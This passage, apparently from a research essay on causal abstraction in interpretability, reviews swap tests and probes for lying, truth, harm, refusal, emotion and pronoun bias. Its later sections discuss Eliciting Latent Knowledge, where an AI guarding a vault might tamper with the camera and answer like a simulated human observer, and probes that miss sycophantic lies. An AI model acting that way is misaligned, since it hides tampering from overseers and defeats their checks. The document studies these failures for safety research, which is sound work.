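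A revision to a causal model is more convincing if it also predicts something beyond the results that prompted it. When Li and colleagues added "o1 and o2" to their causal model, the revised model predicted that this variable would be found somewhere in the network, and the search for it could have failed.

A perfect fit may not be desirable. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple procedure except on one pair of inputs, which it treats as the same although they differ. Adding this exception to the causal model would make the fit perfect. But the simpler model lets us describe the exception as a mistake, and it may better predict how the network will change if further training corrects its errors.

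Testing on new inputs from the same template can't rule out that the variable exists only for that kind of prompt. Geiger and colleagues consider this a growing problem as search methods become more powerful and overfit more easily. They cite research in which finding a causal variable helped predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as checking a price given in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

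## Testing for vague and value-laden concepts

The rule for checking a price is the same in lira as in dollars, so researchers know what a network should answer on the new prompts. There is no such agreed rule for lying, harm or cruelty. It is also unclear what values a variable for such a concept should take, since harm, for example, comes in degrees and has no agreed threshold. Writing two texts that differ only in how honest or harmful they are is also hard. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises a similar problem about honesty. Training a language model to be more honest may change its other attributes, so a causal theory of its behaviour has to specify which of them may change.

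### Is this speaker lying?

An invented example shows how these gaps affect a swap test. A language model reads short scenes in which Tom tells Ana that the museum is open, and answers whether Tom is lying. Each scene states whether the museum is really open and what Tom believes. Two simple causal models are:

- **Falsehood** has one variable, whether the statement is false, and answers "lying" if it is.
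- **Disbelief** has one variable, whether Tom believes the statement is false, and answers "lying" if he does.

The museum is closed in both scenes. Tom knows this in the base scene, but in the source scene he thinks it is open. The statement is false in both, so Falsehood predicts that swapping its variable changes nothing. Disbelief predicts that the swap changes the answer from "lying" to "not lying".

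Now suppose Tom thinks the museum is closed and tells Ana it is open to mislead her, but it really is open. Some people call his statement a lie because he believes it is false. Others say that a lie has to be false, so Tom only tried to lie. This second definition gives a third causal model, Both, which outputs "lying" only if the statement is false and Tom believes it is false.

| Scene | Statement false? | Tom believes it false? | Falsehood | Disbelief | Both |
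|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | Yes | Yes | Lying | Lying | Lying |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | Lying | Not lying | Not lying |
| Accidental truth | No | Yes | Not lying | Lying | Not lying |

The first pair of scenes can't distinguish Disbelief from Both, because swapping Tom's belief changes the answer under either definition. The pair also can't rule out that the location holds the finished answer, which is "not lying" for the source under either definition. A stricter test of Both uses the honest mistake as the base and the accidental truth as the source. Neither scene contains a lie under Both, but copying Tom's disbelief into the base turns the mistake into a knowing falsehood, so the answer should become "lying".

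The network's ordinary answer to the accidental truth already indicates which definition it follows. The swaps then test whether it reaches that answer by combining the two facts. Neither result can establish that the definition is right, and researchers may have to choose a definition before the test starts. If they choose Both and keep only the inputs that the network answers "correctly", they will discard every accidental truth that a Disbelief network labels a lie, so they will lose the evidence that it follows Disbelief.

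### Four ways to make pairs

Templates, like the one for the museum scenes, change a few words and keep the rest fixed, so the concept always appears with the same words. If every knowing falsehood contains "knows" and every honest mistake contains "thinks", a subspace that stores the verb will pass the test as easily as one that stores the belief.

Human editors can vary the wording more. In *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing only one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). The collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value. But many edits were large. On a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (completely different), the edits clustered around 0.28 and 0.77. In one simplified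 example, the editor makes the noise level positive by praising the restaurant's music, which could also count as ambiance.

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to grade methods for estimating how much each aspect affects a model's star rating. Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's by 1.90. Most methods predicted such effects worse than a simple baseline, which finds a different review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's rating of it with that of the original. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) later used the pairs to test interventions on a model's activations, which is closer to a swap test.

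Language models can now write the edits. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) accepts an edit only if it changes the target concept and keeps the number of other changed concepts within a limit. This check covers only the listed concepts, and the language model that writes the edit also labels it. The limit can also be loose. A worked example about fruit has two concepts and a limit of one, so an edit that changed both would pass.

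The fourth method generates texts from a known causal model. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three datasets this way, about workplace violence, disease symptoms and job applications, with 3,247 pairs of texts in total. Each dataset has at least eight concepts. In the job application dataset, an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from the resulting values. To make a pair, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the same narrative outline and personal details, and remove randomness from the choice of words.

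Other features therefore change by design. The pair shows how the statement would have read if the applicant had been a man and his life had differed as a result. A swap test for gender alone would need two applicants with the same education and experience.

Toker and colleagues compared several methods for estimating a concept's effect on a model's prediction. The table gives each method's average error, where 0 is perfect, and how often it correctly ranked the effects of two changes. Random guessing should rank about half of the pairs correctly.

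| Method | Error | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erase the concept with LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Edits by language models did no better than guessing here, although they beat matching in earlier research on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that they did well on CEBaB because people wrote its edits, and language models are good at imitating how people edit. The ranking of methods thus depends on what counts as changing a concept. These benchmarks measure only how changes to the text affect the output, so they can't show where a model represents the concept.

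### Truth

Most experiments on value-laden concepts use steering, which adds a multiple of some direction to the activations. Unlike a swap, steering does not set a variable to the value it has on a particular source input. Researchers seldom write down the causal model they are testing, which is usually a single variable that controls the output.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) has a model answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", then looks for directions that flip the answer. The implied causal model is that the statement's truth determines the answer. But a direction that only favours the word "Yes" would also pass this test. Asking whether the statement is false would distinguish a truth direction from a "Yes" direction, because a true statement should then produce "No".

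Other designs have similar gaps. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses DAS to find a small subspace that flips the model's prediction when researchers swap it between correct and incorrect samples. A subspace that encodes the prediction itself would also flip it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) measures, as a control, how much more steering affects the probability of correct words than of random ones. This rules out a direction that disturbs all words equally, but not one that favours words that sound plausible in context.

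In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has one concept of truth or several. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and a probe trained on any one kind also worked on the others. But these probes performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

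In that last dataset, Ying and colleagues use yet another definition of lying, counting true statements as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, where chance is 0.5. A score that far below chance suggests that the probe had partly learned whether statements are true, with the labels reversed.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. Steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, but steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore encode truth in general without using it to answer. The specific directions might reflect whatever makes an answer typical of its subject or, for the ethical statements, approval of the behaviour described. In the ethical dataset, "I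 told the jury the correct information" counts as true because people approve of doing so.

### Harm and refusal

Chatbots usually refuse requests they judge harmful, so one variable could explain both the judgement and the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares this possibility with a causal model that has separate variables for harm and refusal. The researchers found a direction for each variable. Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task where steering along each should produce a different output. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No".

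| Steering on a harmless request | Usual response to the request | Usual answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses | "No" |

The result in the last row would also occur if the refusal direction did nothing, but the middle column shows that it does affect the model. The evidence for two variables is therefore good, but what each represents is less clear. A reader discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only make the model more likely to produce words it associates with refusing.

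The harmfulness direction might represent dangerous topics rather than harm. The researchers found that the direction varies between categories of risk, which fits this simpler explanation. A better test would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as how to build a bomb and how to report one.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether refusal depends on harm alone or on moral content more broadly. He compared texts about moral and neutral situations to find a "moral subspace" in OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model. He then swapped activations within 42 pairs of matched requests, first in full and then only along some directions of that subspace. The table shows how much of the full swap's effect remained in the partial swaps.

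| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding moral directions beyond the third increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction had 33% of the full effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm and not to the wider moral content. But two-thirds of the effect is unexplained, so the harm direction may be only part of a broader signal, such as wording typical of the requests the model learned to refuse.

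The sample is small, and the paper's confidence interval for the contrast between judgment and refusal includes zero. The percentages measure changes along internal directions for refusal and judgment, not changes in what the model wrote. The result did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where swapping the moral subspace had 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% on judgment, and it was inconclusive in Qwen2.5-7B.

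### Emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. They calculated a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. The model then chose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud, and they converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering the model towards "blissful" on the words describing an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering it towards "hostile" lowered the rating by 303.

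The implied causal model is that an activity evokes an emotion concept, which then affects the network's preference. A single variable for pleasantness could also explain the results. The main axis of variation among the emotion directions has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and bliss and hostility differ greatly in pleasantness. To show that a particular emotion matters, researchers could compare two that are about equally unpleasant, such as fear and anger, and predict different choices for each.

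The directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current piece of text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the Claude character has a lasting emotional state, and they stress that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

The role of emotion directions looks smaller in a more controlled experiment. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied how two small Qwen models classify texts as positive or negative. Probes that used only eight emotion directions classified tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing these directions lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a similar total effect on the activations did. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues note that even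 the effect on tweets could come from sentiment information that the emotion directions share with other directions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a causal model with intermediate steps. It draws on the psychological idea that emotions depend on how people appraise a situation, including how pleasant it is and whether someone else caused it. The researchers changed the directions for these two appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B to alter the emotion it inferred. Using both appraisals allows predictions that pleasantness alone doesn't. If a story describes an unpleasant event, for example, changing who caused it might turn guilt into anger. However, the direction for "someone else caused it" may also encode the word "anger", in which case the model would not need to infer the emotion from the appraisal.

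### Pronouns and stereotypes

For gender bias, researchers have written down rival causal models and tested them with DAS. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used short texts that introduce a technician as "they" and then mention a customer as "she". The model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The three causal models predict different pronouns:

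- **Binding:** the pronoun that the text gave the technician, "they".
- **Recency:** the last pronoun mentioned, "she".
- **Stereotype:** the pronoun that people stereotypically associate with technicians, "he".

Trinley and colleagues searched six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found a subspace for each variable. At the best layers, IIA ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. When they tested each subspace on data designed for the other variables, the binding and stereotype subspaces behaved similarly, while the recency subspace behaved differently. A simpler explanation than separate binding and stereotype variables is that the models have one slot for the technician's pronoun, which either the text or a stereotype can fill.

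The pairs also make the stereotype hard to test. In the published examples, the base and the source are both about a technician, so swapping the stereotype should change nothing. A location with no influence on the answer would pass whenever the model already answers "he". In Qwen2.5-7B, every variable had an IIA of at least 0.82 on every dataset, including the datasets meant to isolate a different variable, so the scores are weak evidence of which variable that model uses.

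The researchers then combined the three mechanisms, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done for binding in longer lists. Across ten models with up to 72 billion parameters, the similarity between the combination's predictions and the models' pronoun probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995. Trinley and colleagues describe this as explaining 91–99.5% of behaviour, but a similarity score is not a percentage of correct predictions. Simpler combinations also score highly. In Llama-3.1-8B, recency alone reached 0.966, compared with 0.970 for all three mechanisms. In one model, leaving out binding raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975. The full combination could have matched this by giving binding no weight, so differences of this size probably come from the fitting procedure.

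### Degrees and disagreement

IIA counts exact matches, so it suits answers such as "he" or "they" better than judgments of degree. A causal model for a graded concept could have a variable for severity and a threshold above which the output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues provide part of the evidence needed to test such a model. They varied only the dose in a message from someone who has taken Tylenol, a painkiller. In later layers, the "terrified" direction activated more strongly at life-threatening doses than at safe ones.

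This shows that the model distinguishes the doses, but not that the direction influences its response to them. To test that, researchers could copy the value along this direction from a prompt about 8,000 mg into one about 1,000 mg and check whether the reply becomes more urgent. Copying it from a prompt about 4,000 mg should then increase the urgency by less. They could measure how far each effect is from the predicted one, as CEBaB does for star ratings, instead of counting matches.

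Disagreement between people is harder to accommodate. In CEBaB, a majority of the five annotators agreed on about 99% of the labels for single aspects, such as whether a review praises the food, but on the overall star rating for only 88% of texts. This is partly because the rating has five options and the aspect labels have three, but people may also weigh the same aspects differently. Abraham and colleagues excluded from the test set every group of edits that contained a text without a majority label. This gives the test clear right answers, but it removes the borderline cases that make a concept vague.

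Researchers could also treat each annotator's judgments as a separate causal model and check which one a network matches. Alternatively, the causal model could predict the proportion of people who would say "yes", and researchers could compare this with the network's probabilities. That comparison needs care, because a 60% probability for "lying" might reflect either disagreement among people about the word or the network's uncertainty about what Tom believes.

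### Description and evaluation

Words such as "lie", "cruel" and "biased" usually both describe and condemn. Two people can agree that Tom knowingly said something false to protect a surprise party and still disagree about whether he did wrong. A causal model of "wrong" therefore needs variables for the facts and a standard that turns them into a verdict. The experiments cover some of these parts better than others.

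| Part of the concept | Example | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual ingredients | What Tom believes, or whether a request could cause harm | Swaps for belief and steering for harm |
| Rule for combining them | Whether a lie must also be false | Competing rules tested for pronouns, but not for lying |
| Degree | How dangerous a dose is | Readings that rise with danger, but no swaps |
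| Verdict | Whether an action is wrong | A few dozen swaps, measured along internal directions |
| Standard behind the verdict | Whether the rules allow deception | None |

Researchers have also found a signal for preferences between responses without testing whether models use it. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained probes to tell which of two responses GPT-4, standing in for human judges, had rated higher. They studied three families of models after six kinds of preference training, some of which made the preference easier for the probes to detect and others harder. Without interventions, it is unclear whether the models use this signal, or whether it reflects something simpler, such as a response's length or politeness.

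Researchers could test the standard separately from the facts with scenes in which only the rules change. In one scene, a poker player bluffs in a game that allows bluffing. In another, the player says the same thing with the same intention, but everyone at the table has promised not to bluff. Swapping the variable that represents the standard between the two scenes should change the model's answer about whether the player did wrong, but not its answers about what the player said and believed.

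## From task variables to human concepts in an AI's world model

Most of the variables that researchers have found belong to tasks with a known solution, such as adding numbers or checking a price. A network that does such a task well must at least distinguish the cases that the rule distinguishes. An AI that models the world at large is under no such pressure to have a variable for consent or cruelty. To infer from the task results that researchers could find human concepts in a capable AI, one needs four premises:

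- **Presence:** the AI has the concept, or something equivalent to it.
- **Use:** the AI's behaviour depends on the concept in the situations and at the locations that researchers test.
- **Statement:** the researchers' causal model gives the concept the right values and the right rule.
- **Search:** the method can find a variable that meets these conditions.

The experiments support Search better than Presence, because researchers mostly chose tasks that the networks could already do.

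### What a failed search shows

Suppose researchers look for gravitational force in a network that predicts planets' positions, and their swaps fail. The network may not represent force. It may represent force but predict positions without using it, which could be true of the Keplerian network that Liu and colleagues trained. It may use a different human description, such as the dimensions of the ellipse, just as Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. Or it may use force as Newton did, but store it in a place or form that the search misses.

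One failed search is only weak evidence that the AI lacks the concept. Suppose, for illustration, that Presence, Use, Statement and Search have independent chances of 90%, 80%, 50% and 70% of holding, and that swaps work only if all four hold. The search then fails about 75% of the time, and a failure raises the probability that the AI lacks the concept from 10% to only 13%. To learn more, researchers have to vary one premise at a time, for example by testing rival causal models at the same location or by running the same search on a network trained to have the variable.

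Success is more informative, but only if the alignment map is restricted. An unrestricted map can match almost any network to any causal model of a task the network solves.

### An AI that describes the world in other terms

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry most about the premise that human concepts are present in an AI's world model. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera without making the video look wrong. To predict that video, the AI must in some sense have worked out that tampering would occur. The problem is how to train it to tell people about the tampering.

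For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The person has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The AI might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is there. Translating is easy in this case, because a translator can search the points until it finds the diamond, then report which of the person's values covers that point. They call the problem "ontology identification" when nobody knows in advance how the AI's variables correspond to the person's.

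Training an AI on people's answers may not produce a "direct translator," which converts its own variables into the person's. It could instead produce a "human simulator," which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. People can label only scenes they understand, and both kinds of AI would answer correctly about all of those. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool the person, which is when the answer matters most.

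Christiano and colleagues consider rewarding simplicity because it might favor a translator, which needs only definitions of the person's concepts, over a simulator, which needs a model of the person's whole way of reasoning. But those definitions may get more complicated as the AI's model of the world grows, while the person's reasoning stays as complex as before. Beyond some size, the simulator could be the simpler of the two.

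Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the feedback is always correct during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that has no preference among agents that are equally capable in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal under that feedback is a simulator. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers share variables, so the problem doesn't depend on a mismatch of concepts. Friedl and colleagues point out that, with a mismatch, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about a variable the AI lacks.

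The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour. Tests on activations could get around it, but they face a similar ambiguity. A location in the network might represent "the diamond is in the vault" or "a person watching would think the diamond is in the vault", and swapping its activations between ordinary scenes would have the same effect either way. To distinguish the two, researchers need scenes in which they know about tampering that the video doesn't show. They can stage some, but only with tricks that people can think of.

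The type of mismatch also matters. Causal abstraction suits an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in objects, because it lets many detailed values count as one high-level value. It helps less if the AI skips the level people care about. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from principles of sociology that never mention what individuals want. Such an AI may have no activations that represent any one person's wishes. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's variables don't resemble anything people would recognise as an abstraction.

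### Whether different learners converge

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect Presence to hold. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that most systems affect distant parts of the world only through a small amount of information, and that human concepts typically summarise that information. Many kinds of learner should therefore arrive at roughly the same concepts.

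*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's terms. For example, suppose two agents see two batches of a thousand flips of a bent coin. Once an agent knows the coin's bias, the first batch does not help predict the second. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. If the agents make the same predictions but explain the flips with different internal variables, the bias can still be calculated, at least approximately, from the variables that either agent uses to link the batches. The paper also shows that translation is not guaranteed without these conditions.

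This guarantees that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find it, and it may be complicated. Many concepts may also fail to meet the conditions. The injury from a punch shows up separately in the bruise, the medical record and the victim's account, so it is a good candidate for a natural latent. Whether the punch was cruel also depends on a standard for cruelty, which this evidence doesn't supply. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of Wentworth's research, separates the broad hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the narrower one that a particular kind of redundant information describes those abstractions. The mathematics could therefore be correct even if real networks learn something else.

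A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones. Alignment becomes much easier only if people and AIs end up with the same abstractions, and competing scientific schools suggest that one phenomenon can have several useful abstractions.

#### Orbits and board games

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary motion, but a search for formulas that described its force laws gave senseless results. Planetary motion should favour the hypothesis, because Newton's law summarises so much in a single short formula. When they repeated the search with a model that was given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it recovered Newton's law in every sample of solar systems, so the search itself was not at fault.

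Liu and colleagues blame the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones until training connected them. Even after training, the best linear reading of these vectors matched the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Without an accurate representation of space, a network can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store a better representation non-linearly.

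Entering coordinates as ordinary numbers removed this obstacle. The Keplerian networks, which received many past positions, still predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian ones, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the design of the network determined which human description it resembled, and the need for accurate predictions favoured Kepler's. This fits better with the view that abstractions are useful than with the view that they are unique.

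Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello by testing what networks carry over to new tasks. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relies on the board state should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one starting from random weights scored 0.71. The trained transformer also distinguished different boards less well (0.62 compared with 0.84).

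When the researchers trained networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board often matched those on the real one. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move. This is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, which tested how a network chooses moves, the task it was trained for. But it shows that a variable can control one behaviour and have little influence on what the network learns next. Likewise, finding a "harm" variable in a model's answers to test questions would be weak evidence that the model relies on it when it plans.

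#### Comparing networks with one another

Researchers have also looked for convergence by checking whether different networks treat the same items as similar. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, more capable models converge on one shared representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the usual measures overstate this convergence, because scores rise with the width of the networks and with the number of layers from which researchers pick the best match. After correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that larger models still agreed more on which items are closest to each other, though not on how close they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the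 best-matching layers, so overall convergence is still an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a similarity of 0.864 between models with random weights but only 0.612 between trained ones. This is a problem for the hypothesis because much of the similarity may come from the models' shared design. Language models also learn from human writing, so even strong convergence on human concepts wouldn't show that an AI trained on something else would learn them.

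### Learning a concept from the AI

People can also narrow a mismatch by learning the AI's concepts. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human supervision. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) extracted concepts from it that seem to go beyond existing human knowledge of chess. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

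Four players are too few to say how often this would work, and practice may explain part of the improvement. The result is still evidence that people can learn some of an AI's concepts even where it surpasses them. However, a player who finds the right move may be unable to state the concept, and a swap test needs a variable with definite values. Chess also provides an independent check, since players who rely on a useless concept will lose games. A new concept of fairness learned from an AI would be harder to check.

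### Variables that predict when a model will be wrong

A more modest position is that researchers need only understand a mechanism well enough to predict what the AI will do. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether causal variables can predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers will be wrong. The paper uses five tasks, including price checking and naming the person who receives something, and changes the prompts for each in two ways that should not affect the right answer.

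Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Use DAS on ordinary prompts to locate a variable of the causal model.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its answer and the contents of the variable's subspace.
3. Copy these contents into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how strongly the outputs change as they should if the new answer came from this variable.

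If the swaps fail, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, so the method predicts that the answer is wrong. The table compares this method with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to detect wrong answers from the final token of the prompt. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

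| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about entities, with different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
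| Longer prompts in an instruction-following task | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed test sets, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. On ordinary price questions, though, the probe did better (0.96 compared with 0.91). Many features correlate with right answers on familiar prompts, but the features the model uses to produce those answers are more likely to remain reliable when the prompts change.

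The method depends on knowing the task well. The score of 0.86 for currencies required a rule for reading "yes" or "no" from the output. A version that used only the probabilities of the first words scored 0.62, no better than confidence. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the causal model described little more than the multiple-choice format. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

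This approach avoids the question of whether the AI's concept is the same as ours, but it could fail in the vault. If the AI answers questions about the diamond by simulating what a person would believe, it will do the same when the camera is compromised. The variable would work as usual and the swaps would succeed, so the method would not reveal the problem.

### Building the concept in

Researchers can also choose a location and train the network to keep the variable there. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* calls this interchange intervention training. It performs a swap in both the network and the causal model, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between their outputs. Unlike DAS, this changes the network itself. If the difference reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to abstract the network.

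One test used images with a handwritten digit in each corner. The answer is the top-right digit if the top-left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The training images never had certain digits in certain corners, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, but the test images did. The causal model has a variable for the digit in each corner.

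| Training | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit from its activations | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Swaps within the same corner | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between corners | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Extra images, made by exchanging quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The swaps between corners produced the improvement. A 1 never appears at the top right in training, so only a swap from another corner can insert one there. The extra images had a similar effect without any swaps inside the network, so in this task much of the benefit came from exposure to the missing combinations.

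Training with swaps had a more distinctive effect on MQNLI, the dataset of paired sentences with quantifiers. Adding sentences built by exchanging phrases gave BERT excellent accuracy but left its IIA very low. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the researchers placed the variable in the middle layers or later. The gains were smaller for networks that followed written commands in a grid world. Accuracy on new combinations involving size rose from 42% to 66%, but on commands that required a new direction of movement it stayed below 1%, or 15% when the researchers also trained the networks to predict the variables.

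A variable that researchers build into a network is not evidence for Presence, because the network might never have learned it otherwise. The researchers supply the Statement and choose the location, which leaves little to search for but lets them use the network to check whether a search method works. The variable is guaranteed only on the trained task, and the network may rely on a different representation of the same concept outside it.

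Building in a concept also requires knowing the right answer after every swap. A program can supply that answer for digits. But people watching the video would have to supply the labels for "the diamond is in the vault", so a variable for what those people believe would fit the training data just as well.
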